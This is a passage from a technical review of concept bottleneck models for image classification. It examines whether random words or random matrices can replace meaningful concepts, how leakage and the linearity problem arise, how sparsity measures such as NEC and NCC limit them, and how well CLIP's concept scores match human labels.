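| Food | 7.79 | 16.23 | 82.65 | 82.50 |
| Pets | 14.31 | 28.07 | 83.61 | 86.01 |
| Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
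| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

(For flowers, food and pets, the long lists had as many entries as GPT-3's full list for that dataset instead of 512.)

With long lists, random phrases give accuracy less than a point below that of GPT-3's attributes on five datasets and slightly above it on the food dataset. The largest gaps are 2.9 points on the bird dataset and 2.4 on the pet dataset. On the bird dataset, halving the number of random phrases to 256 hardly lowered accuracy. With 64 random phrases, accuracy fell sharply, while 64 GPT-3 attributes still reached 64.25%.

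The results for short lists need careful interpretation because Yan and colleagues used a search to select their GPT-3 attributes. Their method learns a few vectors that separate the classes, then takes the GPT-3 attribute closest to each vector. Eight attributes chosen this way reached 31.67% on the birds, compared with 7.02% for eight drawn at random from the same GPT-3 list. With 32 attributes, the figures were 60.27% and 40.58%. The random phrases do not seem to have been selected by such a search, which may explain part of their lower score. Running the same search over a large pool of random phrases would show how much of the gap remains because the phrases lack meaning.

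Another of their experiments comes closer to this, keeping the search and the limit of eight attributes but changing the GPT-3 prompt. Asking for "useless" visual features of each species lowered accuracy on the birds from 31.67% to 19.64%, and asking for random visual features of birds lowered it to 5.85%. The last prompt named no species, so it may also have produced a smaller pool of attributes. Still, the content of a list clearly matters more when the classifier can use only a few entries.

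The list does not have to be written for the classes being classified, though. Yan and colleagues selected 32 attributes from those GPT-3 had written for the ImageNet classes and reached 60.41% accuracy on CUB, about the same as with attributes written for its 200 bird species. ImageNet includes dozens of bird classes, so this changes the concepts much less than substituting random words would.

### Phrases about coloured wings

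Yan and colleagues also tried a list of similar phrases, each combining one to three random colours with the word "wings", as in "red wings". Although these phrases are far more relevant to birds than random words are, they did better than random words only in short lists and did worse in long ones.

Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because the CLIP vectors of random phrases are nearly at right angles to one another. An image vector with 512 entries can be rebuilt perfectly from its dot products with 512 vectors that are all at right angles to one another. The vectors for phrases about wings point in similar directions, so their scores mostly repeat the same information. This repetition matters less in a short list, where the wing phrases do better because they are relevant to birds.

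Variety does seem to matter most in a long list, but the phrases' vectors don't need to be at right angles. They probably aren't, since Bhalla and colleagues, in their work on SpLiCE, measured an average cosine of about 0.3 between random captions. It is enough that no phrase's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The 512 scores then give 512 independent equations in 512 unknowns, which have exactly one solution.

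Near-duplicate phrases make that solution harder to use. If two phrases have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) and an image has the vector (0.5, 0.6), the scores are 0.5 and 0.579. The image vector's second entry can be recovered as (0.579 − 0.99 × 0.5) / 0.14 = 0.6, but this requires multiplying a small difference by about seven. If training keeps the final layer from having large weights, the layer will lose most of that entry.

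The same difficulty may explain why random phrases don't quite match the accuracy of the image vectors. On CIFAR-100, Yan and colleagues got 79.30% by training directly on CLIP's image vectors, about two points more than with 512 random phrases. On cars, the gap was almost five points. The scores probably still contained the information, but in a form that was hard to extract through training.

### Nonsense strings, Roman law and random numbers

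Tapli and colleagues repeated the control with a trained concept layer, using the Roman-law terms and random strings (such as "yeoxs") from their entropy check. They used a ResNet-50 backbone and trained the concept layer to reproduce SAIL's scores. Accuracy on the 100-class version of ImageNet was over 85% with either list. With relevant concepts from GPT-3, the linear model reached 87.96%, or 90.37% when it also learned from an ordinary classifier by distillation.

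*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition of leakage that fits this case well. It compares a concept's score Ĉ with the concept's true label C. There is task leakage if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Y is the class and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. A photograph never contains a "yeoxs", so C is always zero and I(C; Y) = 0. Anything that the "yeoxs" score reveals about the class is therefore leakage, and a bottleneck made only of such strings gets all of its accuracy above guessing from leakage.

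In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer with random numbers instead of using words. They scaled each row to length 1, froze the layer, and trained only the final layer. They compared these random layers with bottlenecks built from three sources of real concepts: the annotated image collection Broden, ConceptNet, and lists written by GPT. They built the real-concept layers with three methods, including Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM.

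On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, a classifier using the real concepts was only marginally more accurate than one using as many random rows. As the number of random rows grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, on the bird dataset, and on a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes.

They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's features from the random scores. The decoder's error fell steadily as they added rows. This is the most direct evidence of how the random layers succeed, because it shows that meaningless scores can still preserve the features.

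### Why enough random scores can replace the features

Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem about this in their work on VLG-CBM. Suppose an ordinary linear classifier computes one class's total from the d features z as

f(z) = w · z + b.

Now put a random concept layer in between, with k rows whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For each random layer, choose the final weights that come closest to f, and average the squared difference over all images. Averaging again over all random layers gives the expected error E(k). The theorem states that

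E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d.

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is their variance along the direction in which they vary most. The limit on the error falls by the same amount with each added random concept and reaches zero at k = d.

The proof uses the fact that a linear final layer can only add up multiples of the k rows, so its possible weight vectors form a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. The layer can reproduce the part of w inside this subspace but not the rest. Because a random subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, it captures k/d of w's squared length on average and leaves out 1 − k/d. The resulting error depends on how much the features vary along the missing part of w, and this variation is at most λ_max. Once k reaches d, the subspace is the whole space, so the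 layer can reproduce all of w.

An invented example with two features shows how this works. Let the goldfinch weights be w = (5, 5), and let two nonsense concepts have these rows:

| Concept | Row | Score for a photograph with features (0.4, 0.2) | Final weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeoxs | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| qkfns | (3, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.0** |

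The ordinary classifier computes 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.0, the same total. The two classifiers agree on every photograph because 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, 1) = (5, 5). The explanation would show that the random word "yeoxs" counted slightly more than the random word "qkfns".

With "yeoxs" alone, the closest available weight vector is 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6), if the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally. It differs from w by (2, −1), which has a squared length of 5, compared with 50 for w itself. The error is small because this row happens to point in nearly the same direction as w. With a random row, the squared length of the error would average half that of w, since 1 − k/d = 1/2.

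### Published models against the bound

Oikarinen and colleagues used the following list sizes for Label-free CBM. The last column gives the factor 1 − k/d for a random layer of the same size.

| Dataset | Concepts (k) | Backbone features (d) | 1 − k/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 1,024 | 0.20 |
| CUB | 211 | 512 | 0.59 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 2,048 | 0 |
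| ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | 0 |

On Places365 and ImageNet, a random layer of this size loses no information, so an unrestricted final layer could copy any linear classifier on the backbone. On the birds, the theorem guarantees much less. The factor of 0.59 applies to squared errors in the class totals, not to accuracy, and a total can be well off without changing which class scores highest. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which the missed part of w lies where the features vary most.

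For ImageNet, the bound may instead overstate the support for the nonsense theory. The theorem assumes independent random rows, whereas Label-free CBM trains its rows to follow CLIP's scores. CLIP computes all of those scores from the same image vector, which has between 512 and 1,024 entries in the common versions. If the concept layer copied the scores exactly, its 4,505 rows would span at most that many dimensions, not 2,048, and some of the backbone's features could be lost. The number of concepts therefore overstates how much information a CLIP-supervised layer can pass on. But 512 well-chosen dimensions may still be enough to tell the classes apart.

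### Why fewer scores may be enough

Random layers can also do well when k is much smaller than d, because the features of real images don't fill the whole space. Schmalwasser and colleagues start from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that a network's features lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

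They apply an earlier theorem about random projections of such surfaces. If the surface has m dimensions, the number of random projections needed to keep all distances between points correct to within a fraction ε is of the order of

m log(d V R / (τ ε)) log(1/p) / ε²,

where p is the permitted chance of failure. V is the surface's volume, R describes how evenly points can cover it, and 1/τ limits how sharply it bends. The number of projections grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. A backbone with twice as many features therefore needs hardly any more random concepts, provided the surface stays equally simple. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it cannot tell you whether 211 concepts are enough for birds.

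In the simplest case the surface is flat, and Schmalwasser and colleagues give an explicit way to undo the random projection. Suppose every feature vector a is a combination of m fixed directions, a = Uz, where U has m columns and z holds the m amounts. A random layer P with at least m rows gives the scores c = Pa. Then

a = U (PU)⁺ c,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by PU. Applying the original classifier to the recovered a gives exactly the original predictions.

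For example, suppose all the feature vectors lie along the single direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the one random row is (2, 5, 1). Then PU = 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. An image with the features (1.8, 0, 2.4) gets a score of 3.6 + 0 + 2.4 = 6. Dividing this score by 2 and multiplying by the direction gives back (1.8, 0, 2.4), so all three features can be recovered from a single meaningless score.

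This may be why so few concepts suffice for birds. Oikarinen and colleagues' bird backbone has 512 features, but it had already been trained to separate the 200 species. Such training tends to cluster photographs of the same species tightly, and the centers of 200 clusters differ in at most 199 directions. If the features were that simple, 211 random rows would recover them.

When the surface is flat, the recovery is linear, so the usual bottleneck's linear final layer can learn it. A curved surface generally requires a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, even if the random scores preserve every distance. Schmalwasser and colleagues also stress that the manifold hypothesis may fail in some settings. If it does, only the weaker guarantee from Srivastava and colleagues remains.

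### Do two linear layers make the concept list irrelevant?

Tapli and colleagues describe the problem more simply. If the concept layer is a matrix W_c and the final layer a matrix W_F, the class totals are

W_F W_c f(x) = W f(x), with W = W_F W_c.

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concepts are mathematically redundant and that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the list. They call this the linearity problem and give Label-free CBM as an example.

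The algebra is correct, but the conclusion needs two further conditions. First, the rows of W_c must span all the directions the classifier needs. With "yeoxs" as the only concept in the two-feature example, every class's weight vector has to be a multiple of (1, 2). The model is still linear, but the concept list limits which linear models it can represent. That is why Yan and colleagues' random words failed in short lists.

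The second condition is that the final layer can use all the scores freely, which a sparse final layer can't do. Copying a given weight vector from random rows usually takes about as many nonzero weights as there are features, or 2,048 for a ResNet-50, but Label-free CBM allows only 25 to 35 per class. If one concept's row points in the direction of a class's weight vector, a single weight is enough. Useful classifiers therefore take fewer nonzero weights with a good concept list than with a random one.

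Results with sparse layers support this, with an important exception. Using CLIP's ResNet-50 and an average of five nonzero weights per class, Srivastava and colleagues got 18.04% accuracy on ImageNet from a random layer with 4,096 units, compared with 52.88% from Label-free CBM. But on the bird images, with a backbone trained on the same species, a random layer with 512 units reached 68.91%, compared with Label-free CBM's 53.51%. Sparsity is a much weaker safeguard when the backbone has already learned the classes, presumably because it separates them so well that five random scores can identify most of them.

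Oikarinen and colleagues also trained sparse classifiers on the backbone's unnamed features, which are another kind of meaningless concept. The results followed the same pattern, with these classifiers doing worse than Label-free CBM except on the bird dataset and ImageNet, whose classes the backbones had already learned.

So the linearity problem applies fully to long lists with dense final layers, but only partly to Label-free CBM. Penalizing the weights may not be enough to avoid the problem. Tapli and colleagues' training objective includes an elastic-net penalty, and their random strings still scored above 85%.

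### What equal accuracy leaves open

If random words give the same accuracy as a real concept list, the real list's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts mean anything. This matters because many papers present accuracy close to the backbone's as a sign that the concepts are good.

A tie in accuracy does not show that the real concepts have wrong scores. A unit called "yellow belly" might respond only to yellow bellies, and a nonsense list could still classify the birds equally well, because the final layer only needs the information to be present in some form.

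Concept scores that describe the image more accurately can even produce a worse classifier. Yan and colleagues trained a linear layer on the 312 attributes that people had marked in each bird photograph, and it named the right species 47.38% of the time. With CLIP's scores for 512 random phrases, accuracy was 64.79%. The human labels are noisy and the list is shorter, but each label records someone's judgement of what the picture shows. Yes-or-no answers about wings and bellies discard much of what distinguishes one photograph from another, which CLIP's finely graded scores preserve even when the phrases are random.

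Clearly higher accuracy with the real concepts than with random words would show that the content of the list affects accuracy, but not that the units detect what their names say. The real concepts could do better because the list contains "a poodle" for the poodle classes, or because CLIP associates a phrase about thistles with goldfinches. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore argue for judging the concept layer directly instead of through the classifier's accuracy.

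### A ReLU in the concept layer

Tapli and colleagues propose to solve the linearity problem by making the concept layer nonlinear. Their version has two linear steps with a ReLU between them, which sets negative values to zero:

c = A ReLU(B f(x)).

Training adjusts A and B to minimize the squared difference between the scores c and SAIL's scores. A linear final layer then predicts the class from c. The whole model no longer reduces to one matrix times the backbone's features.

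With this change, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by roughly 25 points. Results with random strings also varied more over ten training runs. The nonlinear model also did significantly worse with random strings on Places365, while the linear model was hardly affected.

The nonlinear layer also lowered accuracy when the concepts were relevant, from 87.96% to 82.27% without distillation and from 90.37% to 85.56% with it.

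Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowers accuracy by 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. So the ReLU makes the choice of list matter, but a model whose concepts are gibberish still keeps most of the accuracy. Some of the gap may be due to list length, since there were 4,751 relevant concepts and 2,500 random strings.

Tapli and colleagues write that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concept space. The formula suggests a weaker conclusion. The final layer W_F and the second step A are both linear and have nothing between them, so they too combine into one matrix:

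W_F c = (W_F A) ReLU(B f(x)).

The model is therefore a linear classifier on the hidden units ReLU(B f(x)). If there are at least as many concepts as hidden units and A's columns are linearly independent, a dense final layer can produce any such classifier, whatever the concepts are called, so the linearity problem now applies to the hidden units instead of f(x).

The list can still affect the result through B, because training teaches the hidden units to predict that list's scores. Hidden units that predict scores for "striped fur" and "a long beak" probably keep more of what separates animals than units that predict SAIL's scores for "yeoxs". If so, the 25 points measure how much useful information the hidden units lose when they learn to predict nonsense. The comparison reasonably tests whether a list suits the images, but it doesn't show that the final layer uses each concept according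 to its name.

Nonlinearity alone does not destroy information either. Schmalwasser and colleagues' reconstruction still works if the random scores pass through a reversible function such as tanh, although the classifier has to undo that function first. ReLU isn't reversible, but two ReLU units with opposite weights together preserve the original value. A value of 3 gives the pair (3, 0) and a value of −2 gives (0, 2), and subtracting the second number from the first returns the original value. A wide enough layer of random ReLU units could therefore pass all the features to a linear classifier.

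Tapli and colleagues warn that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage. That warning applies to their random-string test, because the nonlinear model they used in it was distilled.

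## Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision

Random words can replace real concepts only if the classifier combines many of them. The score for one random word usually contains little information about the class, but several hundred scores together can reconstruct the backbone's features. Limiting each decision to a few concepts is therefore a natural remedy. "Yellow belly" alone can distinguish a goldfinch from most other birds, which a handful of random words usually can't do.

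Researchers have limited the length of the concept list, the number of nonzero weights per class, and the number of concepts active in each image. These limits shorten explanations and usually lower the accuracy of classifiers that use random words as concepts. They fail when a single unit with a meaningless name can identify a class, which happens in one of the leading methods.

### A short list for all classes

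Yan and colleagues, who ran the random-word control on eight datasets, proposed shortening the whole list. Their method, which later papers call LM4CV, picks K attributes from a large pool written by GPT-3:

1. Learn K vectors in CLIP's space, together with a linear classifier that uses them to predict the class.
2. During this training, penalise vectors that stray from the region where the attributes' text vectors lie.
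3. Replace each learned vector with the closest attribute not already taken.
4. Train a new linear classifier on CLIP's scores for the chosen attributes.

The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance, √((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ)), where e is a learned vector, μ is the mean of the attributes' vectors and S is their covariance matrix. It measures distance relative to how widely the attributes' vectors spread in each direction. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a vector one unit from the mean has a distance of 0.5 if it lies in the first direction and 2 if it lies in the second. Without the penalty, a learned vector could end up far from every attribute, and the closest phrase would be a poor substitute for it.

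On the 200 bird species, LM4CV's accuracy rose from 60.27% with 32 attributes to 63.88% with 200, while LaBo reached 60.93% with one concept per species. A person can read 32 attributes in a minute, but the final layer is dense, so every species has a weight for every attribute and a full explanation of one decision has 32 terms.

### Counting the weights

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class uses and leave the total list as long as necessary. Their measure is the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

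NEC(W) = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and 1{…} equals 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented final layer with three classes:

| Class | Yellow belly | Red feathers | Pointed crest | Black wings | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Cardinal | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 |
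| Crow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 |

The layer has six nonzero weights, so its NEC is 6/3 = 2. A weight of 0.01 would count as much as a weight of 2.0. Because NEC is an average, some classes can use more concepts than the target.

To reach a target NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the final layer with 50 strengths of the elastic-net penalty, from one that leaves very few weights down to one 500 times weaker. They keep the version whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the NEC matches the target. For 200 bird species and a target of 5, the layer must have 1,000 nonzero weights. If the closest version has 1,060, they delete the 60 smallest.

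"VLG-CBM: Training Concept Bottleneck Models with Vision-Language Guidance" reports accuracy when the number of effective concepts (NEC) is 5, which is few enough for a user to inspect easily, and the average accuracy over NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

### Comparing methods at the same NEC

The next table gives accuracy at NEC 5 and average accuracy across the six NEC levels, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone. The random layer has 512 to 4,096 untrained units, depending on the dataset. LaBo has no way to control NEC, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a sparse final layer on its concept scores.

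| Dataset | Random layer | LM4CV | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.55 / 77.45 | 53.72 / 69.02 | 78.69 / 82.05 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 88.55 / 88.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.52 / 47.21 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 65.73 / 66.48 |
| ImageNet | 18.04 / 39.63 | 3.77 / 26.65 | 24.27 / 45.53 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 59.74 / 62.70 |
| CUB | 25.37 / 40.13 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 60.38 / 66.03 |

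They also tested backbones other than CLIP. For CUB they used a network trained on the bird species, and for ImageNet they used one trained on ImageNet itself. LM4CV and LaBo need CLIP, so these tests don't include them.

| Dataset | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 68.91 / 73.44 | 53.51 / 69.11 | 75.79 / 75.82 |
| ImageNet | 41.49 / 61.97 | 60.30 / 67.92 | 73.15 / 73.98 |

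On Places365, VLG-CBM reached about 42% at NEC 5, and the random layer 17.57%.

The abstract of the VLG-CBM paper reports gains of 4.27 to 51.09 points at NEC 5. The 4.27 is its lead over Label-free CBM on Places365, and the 51.09 is its lead over LM4CV on CIFAR-100, although it leads LM4CV by even more on ImageNet and CUB. LM4CV is a weak baseline in this test because its final layer is dense, so an NEC of 5 leaves it five concepts in total for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the random layer can use a different five of its 4,096 units for each class. VLG-CBM leads the best competing method on each dataset in the first table by 4.5 to 18.4 points.

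Accuracy with random concepts drops sharply at NEC 5, except with the bird-trained backbone, but the averages suggest that it recovers quickly as the limit rises. With the ImageNet backbone, Label-free CBM leads the random layer by 18.8 points at NEC 5. Over the five higher levels, Label-free CBM averages about 69.4% and the random layer 66.1%, a gap of just over three points. Du and colleagues compared methods at an NEC of about 30, which therefore gave them a fair basis for comparing accuracy but little protection against leakage.

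The NEC level can also change which method scores higher. With CLIP on ImageNet, VLG-CBM leads Label-free CBM by almost seven points at NEC 5, but by the same calculation it is slightly behind at the higher levels, with 63.3% against 64.1%.

### What a list of the top five leaves out

Many papers explain a decision by showing only the five largest contributions, even if the model uses far more. To see how much this leaves out, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. The prediction changed for 49.21% of images with Label-free CBM, 81.40% with LaBo and 98.34% with LM4CV. With VLG-CBM at NEC 5, it changed for only 0.12%, as expected, since that model already had only about five weights per class.

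*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related test that keeps only the highest concept scores for each image. On CIFAR-100 at NEC 5, this lowered Label-free CBM's accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0%. Even a model with few weights per class can therefore depend on scores that a short explanation would leave out.

Training with few weights avoids this problem but can make the classifier rely too heavily on a single concept, as *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) found. To prevent this, its method switches off concepts at random during training, so the classifier has to learn to use several.

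A short, complete explanation can still be useless. At NEC 5, LaBo's two largest contributions for one bird photograph came from "closely related to the goldfinch" and a phrase about forming flocks with other goldfinches, neither of which describes anything visible in the bird. Such concepts count toward NEC in the same way as "yellow belly".

### When one meaningless concept is enough

VLG-CBM's accuracy on the birds hardly depends on NEC. With the bird-trained backbone, it is 75.79% at NEC 5 and averages 75.82% across NEC values, both less than a point below the original classifier's 76.70%. This could mean that its concepts are excellent, or that each one contains a lot of information about the class.

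As a test, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" but kept everything else the same, including which species each phrase belonged to. The model came close to the original classifier's accuracy using only one or two of these phrases per prediction.

This happens because VLG-CBM searches each image only for the concepts of its own class, so its concept labels contain class information. If "bird pizza" is only on the goldfinch's list, the unit for that concept can learn to recognise goldfinches, and the final layer needs only one such unit per class. NEC limits leakage only if each meaningless concept contains little information about the class, which is not true here. Debole and colleagues also found that leakage in VLG-CBM varied greatly between datasets,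 reaching 92% on photographs of celebrities.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random ones when the model used few concepts. But De Santis and colleagues estimate that making these fairer labels for ImageNet would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

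### Counting contributions instead of weights

De Santis and colleagues also object that NEC restricts the vocabulary too much when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. A class may need more than that to cover its variety. ImageNet's pineapple images, for example, include both peeled fruit and plants in a field, though a few concepts are enough for any one photograph.

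Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. For each image and class, they rank the concepts by the absolute size of their contributions (score times weight) and count how many it takes to reach a fraction τ of the total. NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. In the earlier goldfinch example, the absolute contributions were 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 3.7. The first two add up to 3.5, about 95% of the total, so with τ = 0.9 the count is 2, although the class has three nonzero weights. With τ = 1, NCC is the same as NEC, provided no concept score is zero.

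The experiments use τ = 0.95. On a seven-class skin lesion dataset, De Santis and colleagues' own model used 29 of its 73 concepts at NEC 5, with 69.38% accuracy, and 47 at NCC 5, with 72.75% accuracy.

That model, M-CBM, finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the backbone's features. GPT-4.1 names them and labels about 1,000 images for each, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. M-CBM reached 73.70% accuracy on the bird images at NCC 5, compared with 69.12% for VLG-CBM with the fairer labels and 58.08% for Label-free CBM. M-CBM beat its random-word version when NCC was between 3 and 5, but the two were similarly accurate from about 10 upward. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, because random words still do much better than guessing.

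Neither measure covers how the model computes a concept score. At NEC 5, a class total has only five terms, but each term may still come from a complicated calculation that uses all of the backbone's features.

### A few active concepts per image

Sparse weights switch a concept off for a whole class. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) argues that this is too restrictive, because a concept may matter for only one image in a class. The alternative is a gate that selects the concepts the classifier may use for each image.

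*Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) introduced such a gate for CLIP scores. A second learned matrix turns the image vector v into a probability for each concept, qⱼ = σ(aⱼ · v), where aⱼ is that concept's row in the matrix and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, each concept's gate opens with probability qⱼ. If the gate is closed, the concept contributes nothing to any class.

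To keep most gates closed, the training loss includes a penalty for each concept,

β [ qⱼ log(qⱼ/α) + (1 − qⱼ) log((1 − qⱼ)/(1 − α)) ],

where α is a small target probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the penalty is 0 when qⱼ is 0.01, 1.6 when it is 0.5 and 3.8 when it is 0.9. A gate therefore tends to open only if the concept improves the classification enough to make up for the penalty. Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the concept scores themselves sparse with a different training loss and report 80.02% accuracy on CUB.

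Gates add another route for leakage because they use the image vector directly. A gate for "yellow belly" could learn to open for goldfinches whether or not the belly is visible, and the pattern of open gates could then reveal the species.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared the open gates with the human labels for CUB's 312 attributes. They trained one model on CLIP's scores and another on scores from a predictor trained on the human labels. Both models used the gate described above and CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder.

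| Source of scores | Class accuracy | Concepts switched off | Active concepts that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.7% | 95.5% | 19.6% |
| Predictor trained on human labels | 69.6% | 96.2% | 52.7% |

The two models are equally accurate and almost equally sparse. The model that uses CLIP's scores has about 14 active concepts per photograph, of which roughly three are right, while the model with the trained predictor has about 12, of which roughly six are right. The two birds that Panousis and Marcos show in detail have 28 and 30 attributes, so choosing attributes at random would be right about 10% of the time. The human labels are noisy, but noise affects both models and cannot easily explain the gap between them.

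Fifty participants each saw the active concepts for 30 images and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly. Their trust in a model correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of active concepts that were right, but only moderately with sparsity.

### Splitting the decision over a class hierarchy

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) limits the number of concepts used in each decision by dividing classification into steps. The method averages CLIP's image vectors for each class, groups similar classes into a tree, and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts. For a photograph of a cat, the first branching point might separate animals from vehicles, and later ones might separate pets from other animals and cats from dogs.

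At each branching point, a small linear classifier turns the concept scores into a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned correction. If the probabilities for "animal", "pet" and "cat" are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, their product is 0.53. Concepts for vehicles, such as "side doors", cannot affect the choice between a cat and a dog.

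Random phrases are less useful in such a tree because each branching point gets only a few of them. Wang and Paschke argue that a flat bottleneck needs about as many random phrases as the backbone has features, whereas a tree needs about that many at every branching point. On CIFAR-10, 64 random phrases gave a flat bottleneck 90% accuracy and a tree with four branching points 75%. The tree did about as well as the flat model when every branching point received as many phrases as that whole model.

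All models in the table for a given dataset have the same total number of concepts. UCF-101 contains scenes of human actions, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | NEC, LaBo | NEC, tree | Accuracy, LaBo | Accuracy, tree | Random phrases, flat | Random phrases, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.73 | 6.90 | 90.93 | 91.59 | 89.20 | 76.46 |
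| CIFAR-100 | 184.33 | 55.02 | 70.98 | 72.29 | 68.50 | 62.00 |
| UCF-101 | 190.60 | 45.80 | 84.62 | 84.60 | 79.15 | 72.76 |
| CUB | 357.92 | 109.34 | 65.13 | 65.68 | 52.23 | 47.08 |
| TinyImageNet | 369.36 | 92.12 | 69.86 | 70.79 | 68.78 | 64.89 |

With real concepts, the tree is about as accurate as LaBo, but it loses more accuracy when random phrases replace them. On CIFAR-10, the tree's accuracy is 19.8% higher in relative terms with real concepts than with random phrases, compared with 1.9% higher for LaBo. But the flat models had no sparsity penalty, which partly explains their high NEC. Outside CIFAR-10, the tree still uses 46 to 109 concepts per class, too many for a person to check, and it keeps 72% to 92% of its accuracy with random phrases.

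The tree also relies on the classes forming a natural hierarchy, and it can't correct CLIP's mistakes. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, the active concepts included "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture did not have. Wang and Paschke suspect this happens because CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image rather than with a particular part of it.

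## Checking concept scores against human labels

Researchers check whether a high score for "yellow belly" means that the bird in the picture has one by using a dataset in which people have labelled the concepts. They build the bottleneck from that dataset's concept names, so that they can compare every unit's score with a human label. CLIP's scores usually match these labels poorly, even in models that predict the right class. The scores track the kind of animal and its main colour more closely than they track individual parts.

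### Why plain accuracy misleads

Most concepts are absent from most images, so a labeller can be right nearly all the time without detecting anything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bird photographs show a yellow belly. A labeller that always answers "absent" is right about 950 photographs, while one that finds 40 of the 50 yellow bellies but also reports 80 that aren't there is right about only 910.

| Measure | Always "absent" | Finds 40 of 50 |
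|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| Recall (share of real bellies found) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Precision (share of reported bellies that are real) | undefined | 0.33 |
| Macro recall | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The useless labeller has the higher accuracy. Macro recall corrects for this by averaging the recall for "present" and the recall for "absent". The second labeller correctly labels 80% of the photographs with a yellow belly and 92% of those without, so its macro recall is 0.86. Guessing gives about 0.5, however rare the concept is. Macro precision averages the precision for the two labels in the same way.

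### Three labellers on three datasets

Debole and colleagues ran this check on the models that supply surrogate labels. They used three datasets:

- Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with one object in a room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The class is whether the object is a red pill.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels such as "bangs" and "wearing necktie". The class is the person's gender, which the model predicts from 39 other attributes.
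- CUB has the usual 200 bird species, with the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept.

The labellers were CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. CLIP produces similarity scores, not yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues converted the scores using a logistic regression for each concept, fitted to human labels from part of the test set. This gave CLIP help that the other two labellers did not get. Each cell shows macro precision, then macro recall.

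| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

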